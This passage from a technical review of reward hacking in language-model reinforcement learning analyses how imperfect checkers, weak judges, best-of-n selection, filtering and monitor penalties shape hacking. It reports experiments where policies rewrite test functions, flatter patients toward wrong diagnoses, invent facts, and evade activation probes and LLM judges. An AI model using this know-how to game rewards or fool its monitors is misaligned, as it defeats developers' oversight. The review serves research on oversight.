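| Language model reads the citations | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Checks that the needed features are cited, ignores extra ones | 0.13 | 0.692 |
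| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks that the cited features suffice, ignores extra ones | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

Checkers with a selection error below about 0.1 did little or no harm. The checker with a missing rule scored explanations far too low but usually ranked them correctly, and group-based training uses little besides the ranking. The checker that looked only at the decision gave almost every response the same reward, because almost every response got the decision right. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps taught the policy nothing.

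Optimistic checkers score explanations above their true quality. Both checkers that ignored extra features were optimistic, and under both the policy learned to pad its explanations. In the first run with the sufficiency checker, the reported score reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that an optimistic checker does 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one when the same amount of misranking reaches the policy.

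That asymmetry is hard to see in the table. The checker that ignored extra features and the one that misread features 15% of the time had similar selection errors and left the policy with similar scores. The difference appears only after adjusting for the half of its steps in which the optimistic checker gave no signal. The estimate was also fitted after the runs. In a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1 to 10.5, and the damage from the sufficiency checker was less than half as large. The direction of the effect was more consistent, with positive damage in all ten repeat runs and damage distinguishable from noise in seven.

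The random misreadings did much more harm here than the random errors in Plesner and colleagues' coding runs. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each one, about 80% of responses have at least one feature misread ($1 - 0.85^{10}$), which changes how responses rank within a group. However, the noisy checker's scores didn't mask this kind of harm, because they were lower than the true scores.

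The language model judge was harmless, which surprised Arunkumar and colleagues because it had scored explanations well above their true quality at the start of training. Its selection error and its slightly pessimistic average on the test cases predicted the outcome better than this early overscoring did. The result provides little evidence about weak judges, because it comes from only one run and the judge was a Claude Haiku model, almost certainly more capable than the policy. The judge also only had to read which features an explanation cited, not decide whether they were the right ones.

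### When many prompts share the same wrong answer

A checker's errors can also differ in how much they repeat across prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) varied this repetition while holding fixed the share of wrong answers the checker accepted. Their policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, learning 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker was a fixed rule that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. At one extreme, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and at the other, all 64 had the same one.

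At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97%. When all problems shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16% on average, ranging from 2% to 56% over ten runs, and true accuracy was 84%. The gap between the two cases was much larger when GRPO replaced an exact calculation of the update, with the share falling by about 10 percentage points in the first case and rising by 66 in the second.

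The cause is that all prompts train the same weights. Suppose the policy gives a particular wrong answer equally often to every prompt, a share $u$ of prompts accept it, and the policy's average reward is $V$. On prompts that accept the answer its advantage is $1 - V$, and on the rest it is $-V$. The overall push is

$$u(1 - V) - (1 - u)V = u - V$$

If the policy's pass rate $V$ is 60%, training reinforces a wrong answer that the judge accepts on 80% of prompts and suppresses one that it accepts on 30%. $V$ rises as the policy improves, so a wrong answer can become more common early in training and less common later. The real update is more complicated, because the policy doesn't spread its wrong answers evenly and some prompts affect each other more than others. But when Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model, so that prompts couldn't affect one another, the effect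 of sharing a model disappeared.

Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a judge, each of which removed the same number of wrong acceptances. One removed a wrong answer that the judge had accepted on every prompt, and the other removed wrong acceptances scattered across prompts. The first repair left the policy 8 points more accurate than the second, or 38 points at a higher learning rate. The judge's reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so neither the error count nor the reward would have shown which repair was better.

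### Are hacks inherited or amplified?

Li and colleagues set out to explain why researchers disagree about whether training amplifies hacking. Those who think it doesn't hold that training is robust to a checker's errors, and that any hacking in the trained policy was already in the starting model.

The theoretical case for inheritance comes from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Training removes the responses the judge rejects, but those it accepts all earn the same reward, so their odds relative to each other stay what they were in the starting model. In the three-judge example, a policy that could repeat accepted responses would finish under the lenient judge with 45 correct answers for every ten shortcuts, the same ratio as at the start. The policy in the example ended up taking only shortcuts because its honest attempts kept failing half the time.

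Experiments also support this, including Plesner and colleagues' random reversals and a study Gupta and Joshi describe, in which programming tests passed some incorrect programs. These errors raised the training reward by about eight points without affecting accuracy on a proper test, and the policy didn't come to rely on them more over 800 steps.

The collapses that Egashira and colleagues reported support amplification, and so does a run by Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They first prepared Qwen2-0.5B with example answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected. They then trained it with GRPO on a text-editing task, using a checker that looked at only part of each answer. After 20 rounds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

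Moya and colleagues also derive a condition for hacks to take up a growing share of accepted responses. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a change of the weights most quickly raises the (log) probability of correct, hacked and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share grows if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

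The dot product is positive if learning to give correct rather than rejected responses also favours hacks over correct responses. If it is negative, that learning holds hacking back. The squared term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacks spread more easily when they are already common. In a simple simulation, correctness rose when 10% of accepted responses were hacks at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. But hacking can also spread from a low starting share. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 1.2% of the examples used to prepare six models contained hacks. Two of the six were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

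Gupta and Joshi conclude that most of the disagreement comes from studying different errors. Random errors usually lead to inheritance or merely a delay, and errors tied to particular prompts also tend to do limited harm because the policy cannot trigger them at will. Amplification requires that the policy can repeatedly get the judge to accept outputs it should reject, and it is more likely when the policy can earn little reward honestly. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the studies conflict because the flaws in programming tests differ from task to task, whereas a hack that rewrites the test file works on every task. They present this as a hypothesis because nobody has measured the overlap in full-sized models. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

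### A judge weaker than the policy

Plesner and colleagues ran a small but direct test of a judge weaker than the policy. They replaced the programming tests with a language model that predicted whether the policy's code would pass. With Qwen3 4B judging the 8B policy, the true score rose from 0.49 to 0.70 by step 39 and then slipped to 0.65, while the judge's own reward kept rising. With the larger Qwen3 30B-A3B as judge, the true score reached 0.87 and stayed there. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passes, so the weaker one's problem was accepting code that failed the tests. They did only one training run with each judge, and they caution that the comparison doesn't show which property of the judge caused the difference or whether the policy exploited a particular flaw.

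No study above varies only the gap in ability between judge and policy, so the claims here about weak judges in general are inferences. A judge that can't solve a problem has to rely on signs of quality it can recognize, such as whether the argument looks complete and consistent. Its errors will therefore tend to be systematic, and many will consist of accepting wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues' checker fits this pattern, since it missed far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak one's. The same signs of quality apply to many prompts, and Li and colleagues saw wrong answers spread under that condition.

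A capable policy is also more likely to find such errors. When Arunkumar and colleagues prepared one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, better before reinforcement learning and changed nothing else, the sufficiency checker went from doing no measurable damage to doing clear damage. Weak judges may also add to the incentive to exploit their errors by rejecting correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If correct answers to hard problems seldom earn a reward, the policy has less reason to solve them instead of taking a shortcut.

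A policy that is much stronger than its judge, however, may solve most problems honestly and gain little from a shortcut. Policies also don't learn to exploit every flaw. In an experiment in the same review, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A short trial run could therefore miss a flaw that the policy would exploit in a full run.

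If the checker's verdict is the only evidence of correctness, the training logs can't show whether the accepted responses are correct either. Moya and colleagues prove that, in that case, the complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and weights looks the same whether those responses are right or wrong. In their text-editing task, outside labels for a quarter of the accepted responses were enough to bring correctness to 95%. They used these labels to correct the training update, so the labels could no longer serve as a held-out audit.

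## The verdict as a filter on outputs

Developers can filter a policy's outputs by selecting one to show to a user, fine-tuning a model to imitate the accepted ones, or screening flagged responses out of reinforcement learning. One pass of any filter can raise the share of a bad output only by a limited factor. However, fine-tuning and screening change the policy, so the judge's earlier mistakes already affect the next batch of outputs.

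### One pass through a filter

Suppose the filter accepts response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $a(x,y)$, and accepts a share $q(x)$ of all the policy's responses to that prompt. The accepted responses then have the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{acc}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{q(x)} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(x)}$$

Since $a$ is at most 1, no response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before filtering. A filter that accepts half of the responses can at most double any one response's share, however much the judge overrates it.

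In the running example, 50 of every 1,000 responses are hacks. The judge flags 40 of them and misses ten. About 317 of the 950 honest responses pass the tests, and the judge wrongly flags 16 of those. That leaves 301 honest responses and ten hacks, so $q$ is 0.31 and the limit is 3.2. The missed hacks reach the limit exactly, rising from 1% of responses to 3.2%, because neither the tests nor the judge rejects any of them. Hacking overall still falls from 5% to 3.2%. With only the tests as a filter, it would rise to 14%.

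*Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training 27-billion-parameter models as coding agents, gives figures for a filter that uses only tests. In one early run, the policy copied leaked reference solutions in 12% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks, and these copies made up 43% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. If a developer had fine-tuned on the successful attempts, the share of hacks in the training data would have been 3.5 times the share in all attempts.

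The limit is weak on problems where honest answers rarely pass. If honest answers to a hard problem pass only 2% of the time and 1% of all answers are hacks that the judge misses, the filter accepts about 3% of answers, and a third of those are hacks. Hacks therefore make up the largest share of accepted answers on the problems that are hardest for the policy, where a weak judge is probably also least reliable.

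### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Best-of-n accepts one response out of n, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. The average shift is much smaller than that. Rank every possible response by the judge's score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the policy's responses that score lower. A single sample has a uniform distribution over $u$, while the best of n samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence between the two is

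$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an upper bound that is tight under some assumptions. Ties, for example, reduce the shift, so a judge that gives only whole-number scores from 0 to 10 shifts the outputs less than the formula suggests.

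A small average shift can still include a large change for a rare response. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 samples and the judge always gives it the top score. With n = 16, the developer would select it 1.6% of the time, and with n = 1,000, about 63% of the time. However, if nobody trains on the selected answers, the policy doesn't change, so the evasion gain is zero and the developer can undo the damage by choosing a smaller n.

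### How much selection a judge can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. A reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, learned to predict its preferences. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, so the judges ranged from far smaller than the policy to somewhat larger. True quality rose at first as the policy optimised against a judge, and later fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

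$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The best-of-n curve, chosen from results up to n = 1,000, also fit results up to n = 60,000. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because the divergence is $d^2$, the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak, compared with about 7.4 times ($e^2$) on the reinforcement learning curve.

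This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. It needed far more divergence from the original policy for the same improvement, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, whereas best-of-n always searches around the original. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the two methods by divergence. When they plotted true quality against the judge's own score, the methods looked much more alike, and true quality peaked higher with reinforcement learning.

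They also compared policies of two sizes, 1.2B and 6B parameters, under the same 12-million-parameter judge. The gap between the judge's score and true quality was nearly the same for both. This agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues' results for policies of three sizes, and it is some evidence against the view that a weak judge fails simply because the policy is much stronger. But the models were of the GPT-3 generation, and the results did not show how the limit depends on the judge's training data.

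Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer that question with a bound on the gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the divergence the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons between responses that the judge has learned from, $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and $\sigma$ is the spread in true quality. Allowing more divergence helps only until $K$ reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that point, the judge is choosing among responses that its comparisons give it no information about. For best-of-n, where $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, the largest useful n therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

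In their experiments, judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter reward model and then selected among the responses of a 4B policy, so no judge was larger than the policy. The number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and $n$ went up to 8,192. True quality at the best $n$ closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise. This law implies steeply diminishing returns to data, since raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest judge, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the high percentages are weaker evidence for the exact form than they appear.

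The bound limits the benefit but not the harm. It also assumes that the judge's training labels reflect true quality apart from random noise. If the people who provided the labels didn't notice a certain kind of hack, the judge could prefer that hack no matter how many comparisons it was trained on. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting responses that the starting model had already written, so no policy could discover new hacks.

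In experiments described in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), taking the judge's top-scoring response out of n sometimes raised true quality and then lowered it as n grew, but with some judges quality fell from the start. Noise in the judge's training labels made the problem worse. One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. With a well-chosen setting, it reached the same peak quality as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level. Aminian and colleagues found that this kind of smoothing helps most when the judge is poor.

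### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Developers can also train a model to imitate the outputs they select, as Meta did with best-of-n outputs for Llama 2. In the update formula, the signal is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, so the evasion gain is 1. Rejected outputs become rarer only because accepted ones become more common.

The $1/q$ limit applies to the data, and a model can learn to hack more than the share of hacks in the data suggests. In the experiment with 1.2% hacked examples mentioned earlier, from *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles set as coding tasks, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, hacks included. Without fine-tuning on these solutions, none of the six models learned to hack in reinforcement learning. With fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of the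 time by the end of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero.

Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Two small Qwen models ended up hacking in about 19% and 40% of their responses when 5% of the examples were hacks, and in 45–52% when 10% or 20% were. A third small model reached about 80% at every share, but took longer to get there when fewer examples were hacks. So for some models, a single pass that doubles a small share of hacks could make a large difference in later training.

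These hacks got through because the filter consisted only of tests. Adding a judge helps in proportion to its recall. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents, half of which contained hacks. To imitate a monitor with 20% recall, they removed a random fifth of the hacks, which lowered the share of hacks in the data only from 50% to 44%. The model trained on this data hacked on more of the 99 test tasks than the model trained with every hack removed, which hacked on fewer than about 5%. Because the removal was random, the simulated monitor didn't systematically miss any kind of hack, so low recall alone explains the result.

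Perfect filtering kept the model from learning to hack, but it didn't reduce the model's existing tendency to cheat when prompted. When the prompt in Ward and colleagues' tests urged cheating, the model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, roughly as often as before any training. They trained only one model per method, so small differences mean little.

Training on honest outputs can even increase hacking. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with context distillation, in which a model writes responses under one prompt and is then trained on them under another. The training data included only responses without hacks, but the model still became more inclined to hack. Half of the reasoning traces behind these responses mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The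 model may therefore have learned to aim at the tests from responses that solved the problem honestly. A judge that reads only final answers would find nothing wrong with such data, and a count of the hacks in it would be zero.

### Filtering round after round

In the running example, 3.2% of the accepted responses were hacks after one pass. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the policy on the accepted responses, samples from the new policy, filters again with the same tests and judge, and repeats. Assume that each new policy reproduces its training data exactly, except that its honest attempts still pass the tests only one time in three. Also assume that the judge's errors are systematic, so it always misses the same fifth of the original hacks and always flags the same 5% of honest responses.

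After the first round, every hack the policy writes is of the kind the judge misses. These hacks always get through the filter, while honest attempts get through one time in three. The odds of a hack in the accepted data therefore triple each round:

| Round | Same errors, honest skill constant | Same errors, honest skill improves | Independent errors, honest skill constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3.2% |
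| 2 | 9% | 6% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 23% | 9% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 47% | 11% | 0.8% |

In the first case, the judge flags none of the hacks in the accepted data, and from the second round on it flags nothing. The filter accepts 31% of responses in the first round and 49% in the fourth, but the policy's honest skill is unchanged and nearly half the accepted data are hacks. A developer who followed the pass rate and the flags would wrongly conclude that the policy was getting better at the task and had stopped cheating.

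The $1/q$ limit holds in every round, but filtering doesn't limit the total pressure across rounds. The share of missed hacks grows by the maximum factor each round (3.2, 2.8, 2.5 and 2.1), which takes it from 1% to 47%.

The growth of hacks slows if the policy gets better at honest work, because hacks then lose their advantage in passing the tests. In the table's middle case, the honest pass rate rises from a third to a half, then two thirds, then five sixths, and hacks reach only 11%. This is a reason to filter on tasks that the policy can learn to solve, and to stop once its honest progress stalls.

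With independent errors, the judge has a fresh 20% chance of missing each hack, whatever kind of hack it is. Hacks then get through the filter 20% of the time and honest attempts about 32% of the time, so hacks become rarer every round. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule. If the errors of several checks are independent once we know whether an output is good, each check multiplies the odds of a good output by

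$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{share of good outputs accepted}}{\text{share of bad outputs accepted}}$$

If we count honest responses as good, the judge has a $\Lambda$ of $0.95/0.2 = 4.75$. The tests have a $\Lambda$ of $1/3$, because they accept all hacks but only a third of honest attempts. Together they multiply the odds of an honest response by 1.58 in every round. If the judge's errors are systematic, its factor of 4.75 applies only in the first round. After that it accepts everything, so its $\Lambda$ is 1 and each round multiplies the odds by the tests' $1/3$. Running the judge twice on one response adds little for the same reason.

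Real judges fall somewhere between these cases. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines the long run in a much simpler setting, where the model is a linear regression with eight coefficients and a verifier decides which synthetic data points to keep. One round of retraining on the kept data improved the estimate if the verifier's bias was small and made it worse if the bias was large. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the estimate settled on the values the verifier was biased toward instead of the true coefficients. The analogy is loose because a language model has many more ways to satisfy a judge, but the table shows the same pattern, in which filtering with an unchanged judge can help in the first round and fail by the last.

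A developer can avoid the compounding by drawing every round's data from the original policy, but later rounds then can't build on earlier ones. Changing the judge between rounds could also help, as long as the new judge doesn't miss the same errors as the old one.

### Screening inside reinforcement learning

Filters are common in reinforcement learning, but many of them serve other purposes. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists methods that drop prompts of unsuitable difficulty, for instance, or prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. Screening for misbehaviour applies the judge's flag to individual responses. If $U$ is the set of unflagged responses to a prompt, the update from rewards is

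$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{i \in U} (r_i - b_U)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad b_U = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U} r_j$$

Wong and colleagues exclude flagged responses from both the sum and the baseline, but they keep the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Hacks earn high rewards, so counting the flagged ones towards the baseline raises it and reduces the advantage of honest successes, even though the policy never trains on those hacks. Suppose that passing earns 3 and failing earns 0, and that in a group of ten attempts the weaker model flags three hacks and misses one, while two honest attempts pass and four fail. With the flagged hacks included, the baseline is 1.8 and each honest success has an advantage of 1.2. Without them, the baseline is 1.29 and the advantage is 1.71.

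With the fixed baseline of 1 from the running example, screening and a penalty of 3 compare as follows:

| | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hack | +2 | +2 |
| Flagged hack | −1 | 0 |
| Evasion gain | 3 | 2 |
| Average signal on hacking | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Average signal on honest attempts | −0.15 | 0 |

The average signal on hacking under screening is $(1-\rho)(R-b)$, or $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$. It stays positive unless the judge catches every hack or hacks earn no more than the baseline. Screening therefore slows the spread of hacking, here to a fifth of its unmonitored rate, but cannot reverse it, whereas a penalty can.

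The evasion gain is $R - b$ under screening and $P$ under a fixed penalty, so it is larger under screening when the hack's advantage exceeds the penalty. With $P = 1.5$, for example, the gain is 2 under screening and 1.5 under the penalty. But a penalty that small leaves a flagged hack with a positive advantage, so training still reinforces it. Any penalty large enough to discourage flagged hacks has a larger evasion gain than screening does. The gain under screening also shrinks as the policy improves. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the baseline is 2.7 and a hack gains only 0.3 by escaping the flag, whereas it would still gain 3 under the penalty.

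The earlier example of 100 hacks, 80 of a kind the judge always flags and 20 of a kind it always misses, makes the trade-off clearer. After training time $t$, their numbers are

$$\text{penalty: } 80\,e^{-t} + 20\,e^{2t} \qquad\qquad \text{screening: } 80 + 20\,e^{2t}$$

When the total number of hacks under the penalty reaches its lowest point, 5% below the start, the total under screening has risen by 12%. The judge's recall is then 67% under the penalty and 72% under screening, so the number of undetected hacks is the same in both. In this simplified model, the penalty's only added effect is to remove hacks the judge can detect. That is useful in a finished product, but it also removes the evidence that would prompt a developer to look for the rest.

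The case for screening over a penalty is clearer once whole groups consist of hacks. In the earlier example, where the judge flagged eight of ten hacks, a penalty taught the policy only to evade the judge. Screening removes those eight and leaves two hacks with the same reward, so their advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Pressure to evade the judge can then come only from groups that also contain honest failures, whose lower rewards give the missed hacks a positive advantage.

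Each screening step is nonetheless another round of filtering, and Wong and colleagues' coding runs had 400 steps. If the judge has a fixed blind spot, it misses the same kinds of outputs throughout the run. The measurements so far fit this. In Wong and colleagues' runs, screening kept the policy from changing its internal activations to evade a probe, but it did not stop the hacks that the probe had missed from the beginning. In Ward and colleagues' filtered policies, almost all the hacks were undetectable by the end.

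The policy could also do the screening itself. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a proposal by Daniel Tan that a language model review each attempt and decide whether to keep it in the training data. If that model is the policy, the judge is as capable as the policy and misses nothing for lack of skill. But it also shares all the policy's blind spots, and training on the attempts it keeps changes the judge too. If the policy came to classify a certain hack as acceptable, it would stop screening that hack out, and there would be no fixed judge to reveal the change.

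## Experiments that compare penalties with filtering

The calculations above suggest that a penalty is better for reducing hacking, while screening is better for limiting the pressure to evade the judge. Wong and colleagues tried both on the same policy with the same monitors. They ran each configuration ten times with different random seeds, which also changed the order of the training data, for 670 runs in total. The repeats matter because hacking often took over some runs of a configuration and never appeared in others.

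### Three tasks and two kinds of monitor

The policy, Qwen3-4B, answered without writing out any reasoning first. In the coding task, it could replace the function that tested its program with one of its own. In the medical task, it answered patients' questions, and half of the patients suggested a wrong diagnosis. An answer received a reward of 1 if it agreed with a physician's answer and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient, so the policy could get partial reward by flattery. In the third task, it wrote a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward depended on the number of factual claims, the share of them that were true and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counted double, and the policy exploited this loophole by inventing facts.

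One monitor was a probe on the policy's activations. For the coding task, it was trained on unrelated examples of deception. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector used activations from the model that the policy started from, but this probe used those of the policy itself as it changed, so the policy could evade it by changing its activations without changing its output. The other monitor was a language model, usually Qwen3 235B. On coding responses collected before the monitored runs, the probe flagged 51% of hacks and the language model 67%.

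Wong and colleagues used the monitor's verdict to apply a proportional penalty, to apply a fixed penalty or to screen responses. The standard choice was a fixed penalty of 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests. They counted a coding run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct responses or if the share of correct responses fell below half the starting model's. They included the second criterion because they regarded such a collapse as a way of gaming the monitor.

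### Penalised runs that still ended in hacking

With the standard penalty, most coding runs ended in hacking under either monitor. Policies trained against the language model monitor solved slightly more problems than the starting model, while those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer. Both groups did much worse than policies trained without the loophole.

To find out how the probe failed, Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the starting model and the trained policy and compared the probe's readings. Because the text is identical, a lower reading in the trained policy must mean that the policy represents the text differently. They call the difference in readings representation drift. It averaged −0.24 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1, which means the probe was less likely to flag the same text after training.

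In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned hacks that the probe would have missed even in the starting model. The activations drifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. This order fits the earlier calculation for groups made up entirely of hacks, where a penalty teaches the policy only to evade the monitor.

Training on many hacks could explain some of the drift, because a model might stop representing hacking as deceptive even without a probe in training. But screened runs also ended in hacking and showed no drift, and one penalised run, described below, showed drift without any hacking. The drift was also concentrated in the layer that the probe read and a nearby one, though the probed layer may be where the model represents deception most clearly.

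Wong and colleagues tested 70 features of the text and found that 37 were correlated with how accurately the language model judge classified hacks. Several features associated with missed hacks became more common under the penalty. One rose from 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs to 29% under the penalty. Each correlation was small, so no single feature explains why the judge failed.

### Random errors, recall and the difficulty of the problems

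Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose errors have no pattern to exploit, by reversing a random share of the true labels. The simulated monitors that were 70% and 90% accurate did at least as well as the real ones at both suppressing hacking and preserving performance, even when the real ones were more accurate before training.

Accuracy hides a difference in recall, though. Suppose a hack always earns the test reward $R$ and an honest attempt earns it with probability $p$. The monitor subtracts a penalty $P$ from a share $\rho$ of hacks and a share $f$ of honest attempts. Hacking then earns less than honest work if

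$$R - \rho P < pR - fP, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P(\rho - f) > (1-p)R$$

When the penalty equals the test reward, the monitor's recall minus its false positive rate must exceed the policy's honest failure rate. The policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking emerged, so the difference had to exceed about 0.65.

| Monitor in the coding task | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
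| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |

By this calculation, even before the policy had learned any evasion, the language model fell just short and the probe fell far short. Some of their failure therefore came from ordinary low recall. But Qwen3 235B did no better than the simulated monitor whose difference was only 0.40, which is good evidence that the pattern in Qwen's errors mattered too.

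The condition also has to hold for each problem separately, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. On a problem that the policy never solves, $p$ is zero, and a penalty equal to the test reward cannot remove the advantage of hacking unless the monitor is perfect. Easier problems should therefore reduce hacking, and they did. The starting model solved about 20% of the standard problems, and all unmonitored runs on them ended in hacking. It solved 49% of an easier set, on which 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and hacking emerged about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues extended the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw almost no change, so the easier problems had prevented some hacking, not just delayed it.

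### Evasion that carries over to other judges

Four language models each served as the judge, and their accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well they worked in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B both classified about 85% of coding responses correctly, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

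The policy's evasion of one judge also worked on judges it had never met. Wong and colleagues took three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, in which its accuracy had fallen by 43%, and had the other models classify the same responses:

| Judge | Role in these runs | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Supplied the penalty | 43% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19–50% |
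| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14–51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12–48% |

The held-out judges lost at least two thirds as much accuracy as the judge used in training. This is roughly what one would expect from the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured, and it means that a judge can become much less useful as a check even if it never contributes to the reward. The intervals are wide, and all four judges had the same instructions, which may have given them a shared weakness. Wong and colleagues also suggest that judges that were stronger or had better instructions might have resisted the evasion.

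If a developer replaced Qwen3 235B with one of the other models at the end of such a run, the new monitor would still be less accurate than it was initially. The swap would recover some of the lost accuracy, but probably less than half.

### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

Wong and colleagues wanted one number for how strongly a monitor influences training, whatever form its penalty takes. Their measure, monitor reward dominance, is the average penalty as a fraction of the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps:

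$$\text{dominance} = \operatorname{avg}_{\,t \le 20}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right)$$

In the coding task, $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward of 3 for passing the tests and $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward of 0.5 for code that compiles. Hacking is almost absent in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties in the numerator fall on honest responses. A monitor can have high dominance because its penalty is heavy or because it raises many false alarms.

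False alarms varied more than intended because Wong and colleagues set the probe's threshold on unrelated data. The last column below is a rough estimate of dominance. It assumes a penalty of 3, a pass rate of 20% and code that always compiles. With that pass rate and no compile failures, the rest of the reward averages 1.1.

| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate on coding responses | Recall | Estimated dominance |
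|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 40% | 88% | 1.1 |

At the most sensitive setting, the monitor affects the reward about as much as the task does, even before there is any hacking to suppress.

Higher dominance went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and with more negative drift (−0.24). Developers therefore face a trade-off, but the evidence is weaker for drift: dominance accounts for 42% of the variation in hacking and only 6% of the variation in drift. Part of the gap may arise because Wong and colleagues measured hacking as the share of runs in each configuration that failed, and such averages usually correlate more strongly than single runs. The drift result also covers only probes. The language model judge's dominance never exceeded 0.15, too narrow a range to show a trend.

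Penalties of half the test reward did not stop hacking, and the policy could profit from hacking without evading the monitor. Under the condition derived above, with $P = R/2$ and a pass rate of 35%, the difference between recall and false positive rate would have to be above 1.3, but it can't exceed 1.

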